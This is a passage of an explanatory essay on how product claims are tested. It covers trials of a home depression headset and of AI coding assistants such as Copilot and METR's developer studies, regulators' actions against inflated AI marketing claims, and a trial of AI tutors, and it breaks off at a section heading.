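On December 8, 2025, the FDA approved the Flow FL-100, a tDCS headset for home use made by the Swedish company Flow Neuroscience. *US FDA approves home-delivered tDCS for treating depression* (2025) describes it as the first home brain stimulator to receive the agency's full premarket approval specifically for depression. The approval covers adults with moderate to severe depression who are not considered resistant to medication. It does not cover memory, concentration or any other benefit to healthy people.

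Flow's main trial, Empower, was much stronger than any evidence for the gaming headsets. It randomly assigned 174 people in Britain and Texas to real or sham stimulation, which they gave themselves at home in 36 half-hour sessions over ten weeks. The real current was 2 milliamps. The sham current rose to 1 milliamp and faded to zero within a minute, at the start and again at the end of each session. The primary outcome was the change in score on the 17-item Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression.

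According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025), scores fell by 9.4 points with the real current and 7.1 with the sham. The difference of 2.3 points, or 0.37 standard deviations, was significant (p = 0.012, which implies a confidence interval from about 0.5 to 4.1 points). Scores fell by at least half for 54% of people given the real current and 27% of those given the sham. Quality of life did not differ between the groups. Specialists disagree on how large a difference in scores matters to patients, and the researchers had not set a threshold beforehand. The FDA called the benefit "modest" and judged that it outweighed the small risks.

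The sham did not hide the treatment completely. Skin redness affected 64% of people with the real current and 19% with the sham. At the end of ten weeks, 78% of the real group believed they had the real current, compared with 59% of the sham group. Their average improvement depended on their belief as well as on the device:

| | Believed it was real | Believed it was sham |
|---|---|---|
| Real current | 11.1 points (57 people) | 7.2 points (17 people) |
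| Sham | 8.6 points (43 people) | 6.7 points (32 people) |

People who had the sham but thought it was real improved more than people who had the real current and thought it was a sham. Hope may have lifted their mood, or people who felt better may have concluded that they had the real device. Participants gave their guesses only at the end of the trial, so the results cannot separate these explanations. When analysts adjusted the results to balance the guesses, the difference between the groups shrank from about 2.5 points among those who completed the ten weeks to 2.1 or 2.0. This adjustment is fairly cautious, because it would remove part of a true benefit if feeling better had caused the guesses. The FDA accepted the adjustment, together with a separate study of whether people could tell the two devices apart, but still listed blinding as a source of uncertainty.

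The agency also had to consider a trial of the same headset that found no benefit. PSYLECT, at a hospital in São Paulo, assigned 210 people to the real current with an online behavioral therapy, the real current with a sham therapy, or a sham of both. After six weeks, the three groups did not differ significantly. The confidence intervals extended about half a standard deviation either side of each estimate, too wide to show whether there was a modest effect. PSYLECT was shorter than Empower, with 21 sessions, and participants used the headset unsupervised, whereas Empower's staff supervised the first use and monitored the rest. Any of these differences, or chance, might explain why the results disagreed. A larger trial as long as Empower would be more informative than further argument about these two.

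American patients need a prescription for the approved headset, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approves First Home-Use Headset to Treat Depression in US* (2025), but British customers can buy it over the counter for £399, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA clears first at-home device for depression*. BioWorld's *Neuromodulation for MDD heads home* reports that in January 2026 the FDA approved another home stimulator, Neurolief's Proliv Rx, for adults who had not been helped by at least one antidepressant.

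Flow's publicity cited results from outside its trial. HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Approves First Home tDCS Treatment* quotes the company's chief medical officer as saying that 77% of "real-world users" improve in as little as three weeks. These users were not compared with a control group. In the Empower trial, people whose headset did almost nothing improved by 7.1 points over ten weeks, about three-quarters as much as those who received the real treatment.

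## Coding assistants and the METR trials

Researchers cannot use a sham to hide whether a programmer has an AI coding assistant, as Flow Neuroscience tried to do with its headset. They can still assign access at random, measure the work, and ask people how much they thought the assistant helped. When the evaluation organization METR did this in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower. When METR repeated the trial later that year, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

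These trials measure programmers' performance with the tool. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomized trial of 52 developers that measured their own ability. AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when developers used it for explanations.

### Early results for GitHub Copilot

Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's code-hosting site GitHub, originally suggested lines or whole functions as the programmer typed. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial from May and June 2022 in which 95 freelance programmers wrote a small web server as fast as they could. A random 45 of them had Copilot. Each programmer was timed until the program passed 12 automatic tests, and faster work earned higher pay. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes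 on average and the control group 161, a reduction of 55.8% with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%.

The averages exclude 10 people in the Copilot group and 15 in the control group who never finished. Excluding them probably made the control group look faster than it was, so it does not explain the result. The task is a bigger limitation. Writing a basic web server is a standard exercise that requires no knowledge of an existing program, and the code probably resembles much of what AI models learned from. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub.

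Afterwards, the Copilot users estimated on average that the tool had made them 35% more productive. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also estimated 35%, so using the tool may have had little effect on the users' estimates.

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer each ran an experiment on real work, giving Copilot to a random subset of developers before the rest. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, pools the three experiments and reports that the 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with the tool. The standard error was 10.3 points, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%, and results varied between companies. Less experienced developers gained more. MIT Sloan reports that the companies designed and ran the experiments and the academics analyzed the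 data.

The researchers counted each finished *pull request*, a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to review, as a completed task. A developer with an assistant might split the same work into more, smaller pull requests, which would raise the count without producing more software.

### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

METR designed its trial to avoid both problems, the artificial task and the elastic count. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large *open-source* projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial went as follows:

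1. Each programmer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and split most large ones into pieces of two hours or less.
2. The programmer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. If so, they could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it would not help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.
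4. The programmer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it for the project's normal review. They made any changes the reviewer asked for, then reported the total time.

The programmers defined each task before the coin flip, so they could not seem more productive with AI by dividing the work differently. Each programmer also worked under both conditions, which kept differences in skill from distorting the comparison.

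The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. By chance, the tasks in the first group were slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty using the equation

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F*

Here *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI. The coefficient β is used to compare times with and without AI for tasks with the same forecast, and *e*^β − 1 converts it to a percentage change in time. The raw averages differed by 34%, and adjusting for the forecast reduced the difference to 19%. The first four rows below show what people expected or believed.

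| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the work | 24% less |
| Programmers' belief after the work | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more (interval from 2% to 39% more) |

Even after they had done the work, the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their completion time by about 39 percentage points. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI, 0.59 without), so they could judge time in general but not the difference AI made. Redick's dual n-back group also reported gains that the tests did not confirm, but METR's programmers were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

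Programmers may have thought AI saved them time because the work took less effort. Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. Some said the work felt easier, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Those using Cursor accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one lost at least an hour on AI attempts before discarding them all.

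### Objections to the 2025 result

The sample was small, and the researchers recruited the 16 programmers partly through their own professional contacts. The interval widened somewhat when they allowed for these 16 being a sample of programmers, and with a lower end at 2%, it would not take much widening to include zero. The trial is therefore better evidence against the forecast 24% gain than for a slowdown of exactly 19%.

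The setting also favored the humans. Someone who has maintained a program for five years knows things about it that an AI model could not learn from reading the code. The programmers slowed down more on tasks with which they had more experience, though the researchers warn that they had too little data to rely on such comparisons. As Becker and colleagues note, people who join an unfamiliar project or start a new one may well gain from the same tools.

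Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but most had spent tens to hundreds of hours with AI models, METR gave them basic training, and the slowdown was similar when the researchers excluded each person's first eight tasks with AI. The only sign that practice helped came from one programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second programmer told METR that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this person down, and including their tasks reduced the estimated gain for experienced users to roughly zero.

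The lengths of the screen recordings support the programmers' self-reported times, giving almost the same result on the same tasks (25% against 24%). Programmers may still have done more work when they used AI. They wrote 47% more code with it, relative to the forecast length of the task, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.16), and longer code is not necessarily better.

The most important objection today is that the trial is old. The programmers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, with models that AI companies soon surpassed. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they could believe AI had slowed them down then, but found it much harder to believe only months later. The participant also admitted to keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without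 AI.

### The trial that people would not join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including *agents* (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision). Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the trial's estimates but warned readers not to rely on them.

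| Programmers | Effect of allowing AI on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Returning, late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New, late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The intervals for both late-2025 results include zero. The change among the returning programmers is suggestive, but it is based on ten people, and the first two intervals in the table overlap slightly.

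METR (2026) gives several reasons why the data are unreliable. A growing share of programmers refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial lacked some of the people who expected the most from AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to work without AI.

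Some programmers did not finish all the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it is. Time was also hard to record. A programmer who starts an agent and does something else for 40 minutes could count all of those minutes or none, and a programmer running several agents faces this choice constantly.

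Random assignment cannot repair the damage from withheld tasks, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people submit. Suppose that a programmer has 100 tasks, each of which would take an hour without AI. AI saves 50% of the time on 30 of them and 5% on the other 70. The programmer withholds the 30 tasks on which AI helps most. The trial then shows a saving of 5%, but the saving across all the work is

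0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 5% = 18.5%

Recruiting ten times as many such programmers would only measure the 5% more precisely. The error grows if the withheld tasks are longer. If each of them would take three hours without AI, all the work would take 160 hours without AI and 111.5 hours with it, a saving of about 30%.

The example assumes that programmers know which tasks AI will speed up. In the first trial they overestimated its help on average, so AI may save less time on the withheld tasks than people expect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), by an outside analyst who writes as TFD, estimates from METR's data that AI saved 6% of the time overall, 12% on tasks where the programmer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Programmers therefore seem able to predict to some extent where AI helps, though much less well than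 they think.

TFD then assumed that half the tasks and programmers were missing and that AI helped these about as much as the most favorable cases in the data, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that lean toward a large effect and does not offer the figure as a best guess, since nobody has data on tasks that programmers never submitted. METR thinks that AI probably sped up programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its own estimates are probably too low.

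METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and a return to set tasks like the web server. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

### Speed and value

If AI cuts the programmer's 20-hour task to two hours, it saves 18 hours only if the programmer would otherwise have done the task. If they would have skipped it, AI has saved no time, and the gain is the value of the finished work minus the two hours it took.

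METR (2026) separates three measures of uplift in a note on task substitution. *Uplift on old tasks* is how much faster people do the work they would have chosen without AI. *Uplift on new tasks* is how much faster they do the work they choose once they have AI. *Uplift in value* is how much more their work is worth. METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and produces four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for each pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still divides the day equally between the two, so the output becomes four documents and eight pull requests.

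The old tasks now take 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 33% (8/6). The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI and now take 8, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value lies between the two. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

These figures are increases in output per hour, while those from the trials are time savings. A 33% uplift equals a 25% time saving. The three measures also diverge quickly as AI improves. In METR's second example, pull requests take five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the figures become 67%, 124% and 200%. An engineer could then honestly report working three times as fast on current tasks while producing only 2.24 times the value.

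The ordering depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and choosing their work sensibly. A programmer who wrongly believes that AI saves 20% of their time may shift toward tasks on which it makes them slower. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, an elaborate dashboard for a small data set might have taken a week to build without AI, but it isn't necessarily worth a week's pay.

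### A survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. On three differently worded questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The lower figures for value fit METR's reasoning, but the survey cannot show whether any of these figures is right.

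METR found the answers broadly consistent and removed only 3% of respondents for anomalies, although two value questions meant to measure the same quantity produced noticeably different answers. It considers averages this high plausible but gives tentative reasons to suspect exaggeration. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. They might be better calibrated, or they might have learned to expect small gains, which would be an expectation effect in the other direction.

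Survey respondents estimated that the value of their work in March 2025 was 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. Programmers in the first METR trial did many of their tasks that same month and were slower with AI. The two results do not contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed. But the programmers in the trial also believed they had gained from AI, and their belief, unlike that of the survey respondents, could be checked against a measurement.

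Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so. Lumosity's testimonial contest similarly attracted satisfied users, although METR was trying to find the truth and disclosed the problem. The survey is larger and more detailed than the surveys that AI companies such as Anthropic have run among their own staff. For future surveys, METR recommends asking managers about the value of other people's work, since managers may judge it better than the people who do it.

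### More code and not much more software

Researchers have used so many measures of programmers' productivity that their results are hard to combine. In their systematic review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures, with a typical study using about five. They conclude that coding assistants can help but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for all circumstances.

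The largest recent studies of agents are not randomized. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, examined Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. They estimated how many pull requests adopters would have completed without the agents, using engineers who never tried either one as the comparison group. Adopters completed 24% more than predicted (interval from 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain lasted for the four months of the study. Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools, so this gain was in addition to any from those tools.

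But engineers chose whether to adopt an agent. The researchers reran the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, and it correctly showed no effect. This makes it less likely that the adopters were already improving faster, but some may have begun a busy project in January and picked up an agent to help with it. Engineers also completed more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on more days, but a busy week could cause both. The link between more use and more gain among Lumosity's users has the same weakness. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the pull request result as an association. They work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and acknowledge that this may have influenced their interpretation.

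Pull requests are still a long way from software that someone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, the adopters' output compared with the matched developers' was:

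| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 |

A company could accurately advertise the figure in any row of this table, though the first is more than 13 times the last. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. When people's time limits those steps, writing code faster mostly lengthens the queue. They also found that the number of new apps had risen overall across four app marketplaces, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or customers may take time to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

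Independent evidence supports the queue explanation. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents increased coding productivity, but reviews took longer, more of the code needed revision, and only part of the gain reached the companies' output.

A randomized trial published in December 2026 found a similar pattern in research. In March, Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not adopted coding agents, gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group for six months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had no commercial reason to prefer the result on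 papers.

Anthropic recruited people who had not yet adopted agents. This largely avoided the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial, but the results may not apply to enthusiasts. Researchers who had already adopted agents produced more research than those who had not, which could be due to the agents or to the kind of researcher who tries them early. The control group could also use AI, and a quarter of its members used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those given Claude Code. The trial therefore compared free access to one product with whatever AI the researchers would have used anyway. Six months is also a short time to turn a new project into a paper, so some of the additional projects may still produce one.

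## AI products and advertising law

The programmers in METR's study believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Microsoft used the same kind of self-assessment to advertise Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. Its website claimed that "67%, 70%, and 75% of users say they are more productive" over 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks. In 2025 the National Advertising Division, which the American advertising industry set up in 1971 to police itself, reviewed the claim.

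### A survey of how productive people felt

According to the National Advertising Division's decision in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft's evidence was a survey of 885 people who had used Copilot at work. The survey asked them to rate their agreement with statements about Copilot's benefits on a five-point scale, but did not measure their work.

The Division applied the factors from the Pfizer sunburn case and found that the survey showed perceived rather than actual productivity. It added that people know what Copilot is for, which may bias their answers. Microsoft argued that people must perceive a benefit before they will use a tool and gain from it. That is probably true, but it explains why people adopt Copilot without showing how much more work they do with it.

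Microsoft's claim was literally accurate because it reported only what users "say", but the Division decided that the exact percentages and time periods still made it an objective claim. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. That is a much lower standard than the one in the FTC's order against Lumosity's maker, which requires randomized trials for claims about performance at work.

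The rising percentages have another weakness, which the Division did not discuss. The survey compared people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time, so the increase does not necessarily mean that anyone became more productive. Suppose that 100 people start using Copilot and 67 like it. If 11 of the other 33 stop using it, 67 of the remaining 89 like it, or 75%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

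Microsoft did better where it had direct evidence. Demonstrations satisfied the Division that Copilot could summarize documents and draft text. The advertising did not mention limits on file size, but usage data showed that few people reached them. But the Division objected to the word "seamlessly", because one version of Copilot, Business Chat, could produce only text that users had to copy into Word or PowerPoint.

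During the inquiry, Microsoft permanently withdrew five other claims, including that people completed everyday tasks 29% faster and that customers could expect a return of 112% to 457% over three years, so the National Advertising Division did not judge the evidence for them. Microsoft disagreed with some of the Division's conclusions but promised to follow its recommendations, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025). The Division cannot fine advertisers, but it can refer them to the FTC if they refuse to cooperate.

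### Accuracy figures

Government agencies can do more than recommend. The companies in this table all settled, so no court tested the allegations in the third column.

| Seller | Claim | What the authorities alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, an online legal service | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had not tested whether the service matched a lawyer | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
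| Evolv, a maker of security scanners | Its AI scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | They missed weapons and stopped people carrying harmless items | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Workado, which sells a detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy | 53% accuracy on general text | No accuracy claims without reliable evidence |
| Pieces Technologies, which sells software to hospitals | Less than one severe error per 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | It must explain such figures; no fine |
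| Cox Media Group and two marketing firms | Their AI aimed advertisements using overheard conversations | They resold email lists | $930,000 |
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 |

Workado claimed its AI text detector was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the FTC (2025). The company said it had trained the detector on material including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that the FTC alleged Workado had used only academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. Independent testing on general-purpose content found 53% accuracy, which the FTC compared to a coin toss, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with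 FTC Over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025). A detector can do well on abstracts and badly on blog posts, so an accuracy figure means little unless the seller states what kind of text it applies to.

An accuracy figure of 98% could mislead a teacher even if it were true. If AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, a detector that was right 98% of the time about both human and AI writing would catch 49 of the 50 AI essays but also flag 19 of the 950 human ones. More than a quarter of the accused students (19 of 68) would be innocent. At 53% accuracy, about 94% of the accused students would be innocent.

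Evolv's scanners show why a seller has to report missed weapons and false alarms together. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner at a school failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another student. When officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. Almost any detector can miss fewer weapons by stopping more unarmed people. A company that tests for missed weapons at high sensitivity and for false alarms at low sensitivity could report two good results that no customer would get at the same time.

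Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI product that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious invented or false statements) of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024, Texas's attorney general announced a settlement over this and similar figures. Pieces denied wrongdoing.

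To be reasonably sure that the rate of severe errors was below one in 100,000, a company would need reviewers to check about 300,000 summaries against patients' records without finding one. If the rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of finding none in that many summaries would be about 5%, or (1 − 1/100,000)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. At five minutes per summary, the work would take 25,000 hours. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe". Under the settlement, Pieces must disclose how it defines and calculates any such measure that it advertises, or have an independent auditor check its claims.

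The FTC has challenged other claims about what AI tools can do. AccessiBe agreed to pay $1 million in 2025 over its claim that an AI tool could make any website accessible to people with disabilities. IntelliVision settled charges that it lacked evidence for its advertised claim that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias.

### Earnings and imaginary products

In September 2024 the FTC announced five actions under the name Operation AI Comply. *Rewriting Rytr*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith, describes three of them as "deceptive business opportunity" cases. Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine offered online stores that were supposed to earn money with the help of AI. The FTC alleged that Ascend's customers alone had lost at least $25 million. Customers can check a promise of earnings against their own bank statements, and the FTC had been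 suing over false earnings promises for decades before sellers added AI to them.

The group also included DoNotPay. The FTC alleged that the company had neither tested whether its "robot lawyer" worked as well as a human lawyer nor employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal services. As with Lumosity, the FTC could bring a case based on the lack of evidence alone.

Cox Media Group told small businesses that its "Active Listening" service used AI to detect relevant conversations near people's smart devices and target those people with local advertisements. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data and did not reliably place advertisements where customers wanted them. Cox and its partners, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. They also claimed that people had opted in to the listening by accepting terms of service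 when they installed apps. The FTC did not accept this as consent, and said that collecting people's voices on that basis would have been illegal if the product had worked.

The FTC (2026) made the orders final on August 27. Cox had to pay $880,000 and each partner $25,000. The agency will use the money to compensate Cox's customers. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*.

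False claims about AI also mislead investors. Delphia, in the table, told clients that its AI used their data to predict which companies would do well. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, fined it in March 2024. A year later, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million for the app, which was supposed to complete purchases using AI. According to the indictment, workers overseas completed them by hand, and the rate of automation was effectively zero.

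### Why the FTC withdrew its Rytr order

The remaining company in the 2024 group, Rytr, sold an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews, and some users generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr accepted an order banning it from offering any service for writing reviews, but in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside with the company's consent. Andrew Ferguson, one of two commissioners who had voted against the order, had since become chairman.

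*Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives legal reasons and a political one for dropping the FTC's earlier order against Rytr. The original complaint accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people. The new majority said that the tool had honest uses, such as writing a first draft, and that the complaint did not show that Rytr knew of false reviews or even that anyone had published one. It also found too little evidence of consumer harm to call the service unfair. The political reason was the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

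The Rytr order did not relax the FTC's rules on evidence, because the case was about what customers might do with the tool, not whether the company had exaggerated what it could do. In the same order, the commissioners promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive people about their AI's abilities, and cited DoNotPay as an example. They finished the Workado case in August 2025 and brought the Cox case the next year. They also accused Cox's two partners of supplying the means to deceive by providing false marketing material about the product itself.

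### The 2026 proposal on altered outputs

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that would apply advertising law to how companies design AI models. In an executive order, President Trump had told the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains the reasoning. AI companies have represented, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may be deceiving its customers. It can avoid this by disclosing the goal, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

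The FTC also argued that complying with a state law would not excuse such deception, and that federal law may override state laws that require it. Its main example was a Colorado law, revised in May 2026, that could make AI companies liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products.

Critics of the proposal disputed that a model has a neutral output for a company to distort. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, pointed out that a language model becomes useful only after its developers train it to prefer some answers over others. They argued that those choices are protected speech, and that the government cannot require a disclaimer about them, just as it could not make a newspaper carry one about its editorial aims. But they accepted that the FTC can police AI companies' marketing claims.

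The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 19 other states and the District of Columbia added that correcting biased data can make a model more accurate. They argued that the FTC cannot override state law with a policy statement because that power belongs to Congress and the courts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shared the FTC's worry about state laws but urged the agency to use its own power sparingly.

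Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objected that the FTC had not identified any false advertisement or deceived consumer. This is the most serious objection about evidence. If a company promises neutral answers and secretly trains its model to slant them, the FTC can already sue over the promise. The proposal matters most when a company has made no such promise and the FTC would have to infer one.

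The proposal is also oddly lenient about ordinary mistakes. In the FTC's view, false statements caused by the technology's limits (*hallucinations*) do not in themselves break the law, though misstating how often they occur might. The state attorneys general doubted that this position will last, because developers may become able to prevent such errors by design. Developers already have some choice, since they can train a model to admit ignorance more often, though it will then answer fewer questions. If AI companies do implicitly promise accuracy, the reasonable-basis rule should require them to have evidence for it, whether or not they have an ideological goal.

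BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. Even if the FTC adopted its proposed statement, it would therefore have to win a lawsuit to enforce it. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, examined what the major AI providers tell their customers and concluded that the FTC may have no viable case under the proposal.

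### Claims that regulators have left alone

The enforcement cases mostly involve claims about accuracy, earnings and products that did not exist. These claims are fairly easy to check. An investigator can run Workado's detector on a sample of ordinary text, or ask Cox where its data came from, and neither check needs a control group.

Claims about a model's capabilities have not led to comparable cases. Companies usually state them as scores on published tests, and a score can be accurate but give the buyer little information about everyday use. Phrases such as "our most capable model" are usually too vague to count as factual claims. Experts have not agreed on what evidence a capability claim needs. After the Workado settlement, Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) advised clients that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing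 and would probably involve information about how a company had trained and tested its model.

Regulators have also rarely challenged general productivity claims, although the reasonable-basis rule covers them. The closest AI case is probably the FTC's 2025 suit against Air AI, which sold software that was supposed to replace human sales staff, but that complaint also concerned promised earnings and refunds.

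The evidence and the buyers probably explain this. Sellers of coding assistants can cite randomized trials, such as the early trials of GitHub Copilot. A regulator would have to argue about whether those results apply to other work, which is much harder than showing that a product does not exist. The buyers are often companies with their own technical staff. Microsoft told the Division that its customers typically spend about nine months in the sales process and can ask questions throughout. The Division replied that later conversations cannot cure a misleading advertisement. A company can also run its own trial before buying, but if it only asks employees whether they feel more productive, it will repeat the mistake in Microsoft's survey.

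## AI tutors and what students learn

Companies advertise AI tutors as ways to learn, whereas they advertise coding assistants and office software mostly as ways to work faster. Like the claims for brain training, the claim for AI tutors is about a person's own ability, so researchers have to test students after taking the tutor away. They also have to check whether a gain is near or far transfer, because a student who has practised fractions with a chatbot may have become better at mathematics or only at those fractions.

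### Practice with help and an exam without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which students had an AI tutor and then lost access to it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study was a randomized trial at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

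Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the university where most of the team works, describes the three groups. One practised with a chat program much like ChatGPT. Another used a version that teachers had helped to prepare, which gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. Everyone then took an exam without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, which the team published in a journal in 2025:

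| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with control | Exam without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

The usual explanation is that students with the ordinary chatbot asked for answers and skipped the work that would have taught them. The hint version seems to have prevented the harm, but students who used it did not visibly learn more than those who practised without a chatbot. A company selling that version could truthfully advertise the 127%, and parents would probably take it to mean their children would learn more.

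The trial covered only six hours of lessons at one school and used a model from 2023, so it cannot show whether students who kept using the ordinary chatbot for a year would fall further behind or learn to use it better.

### Three trials in ordinary classes

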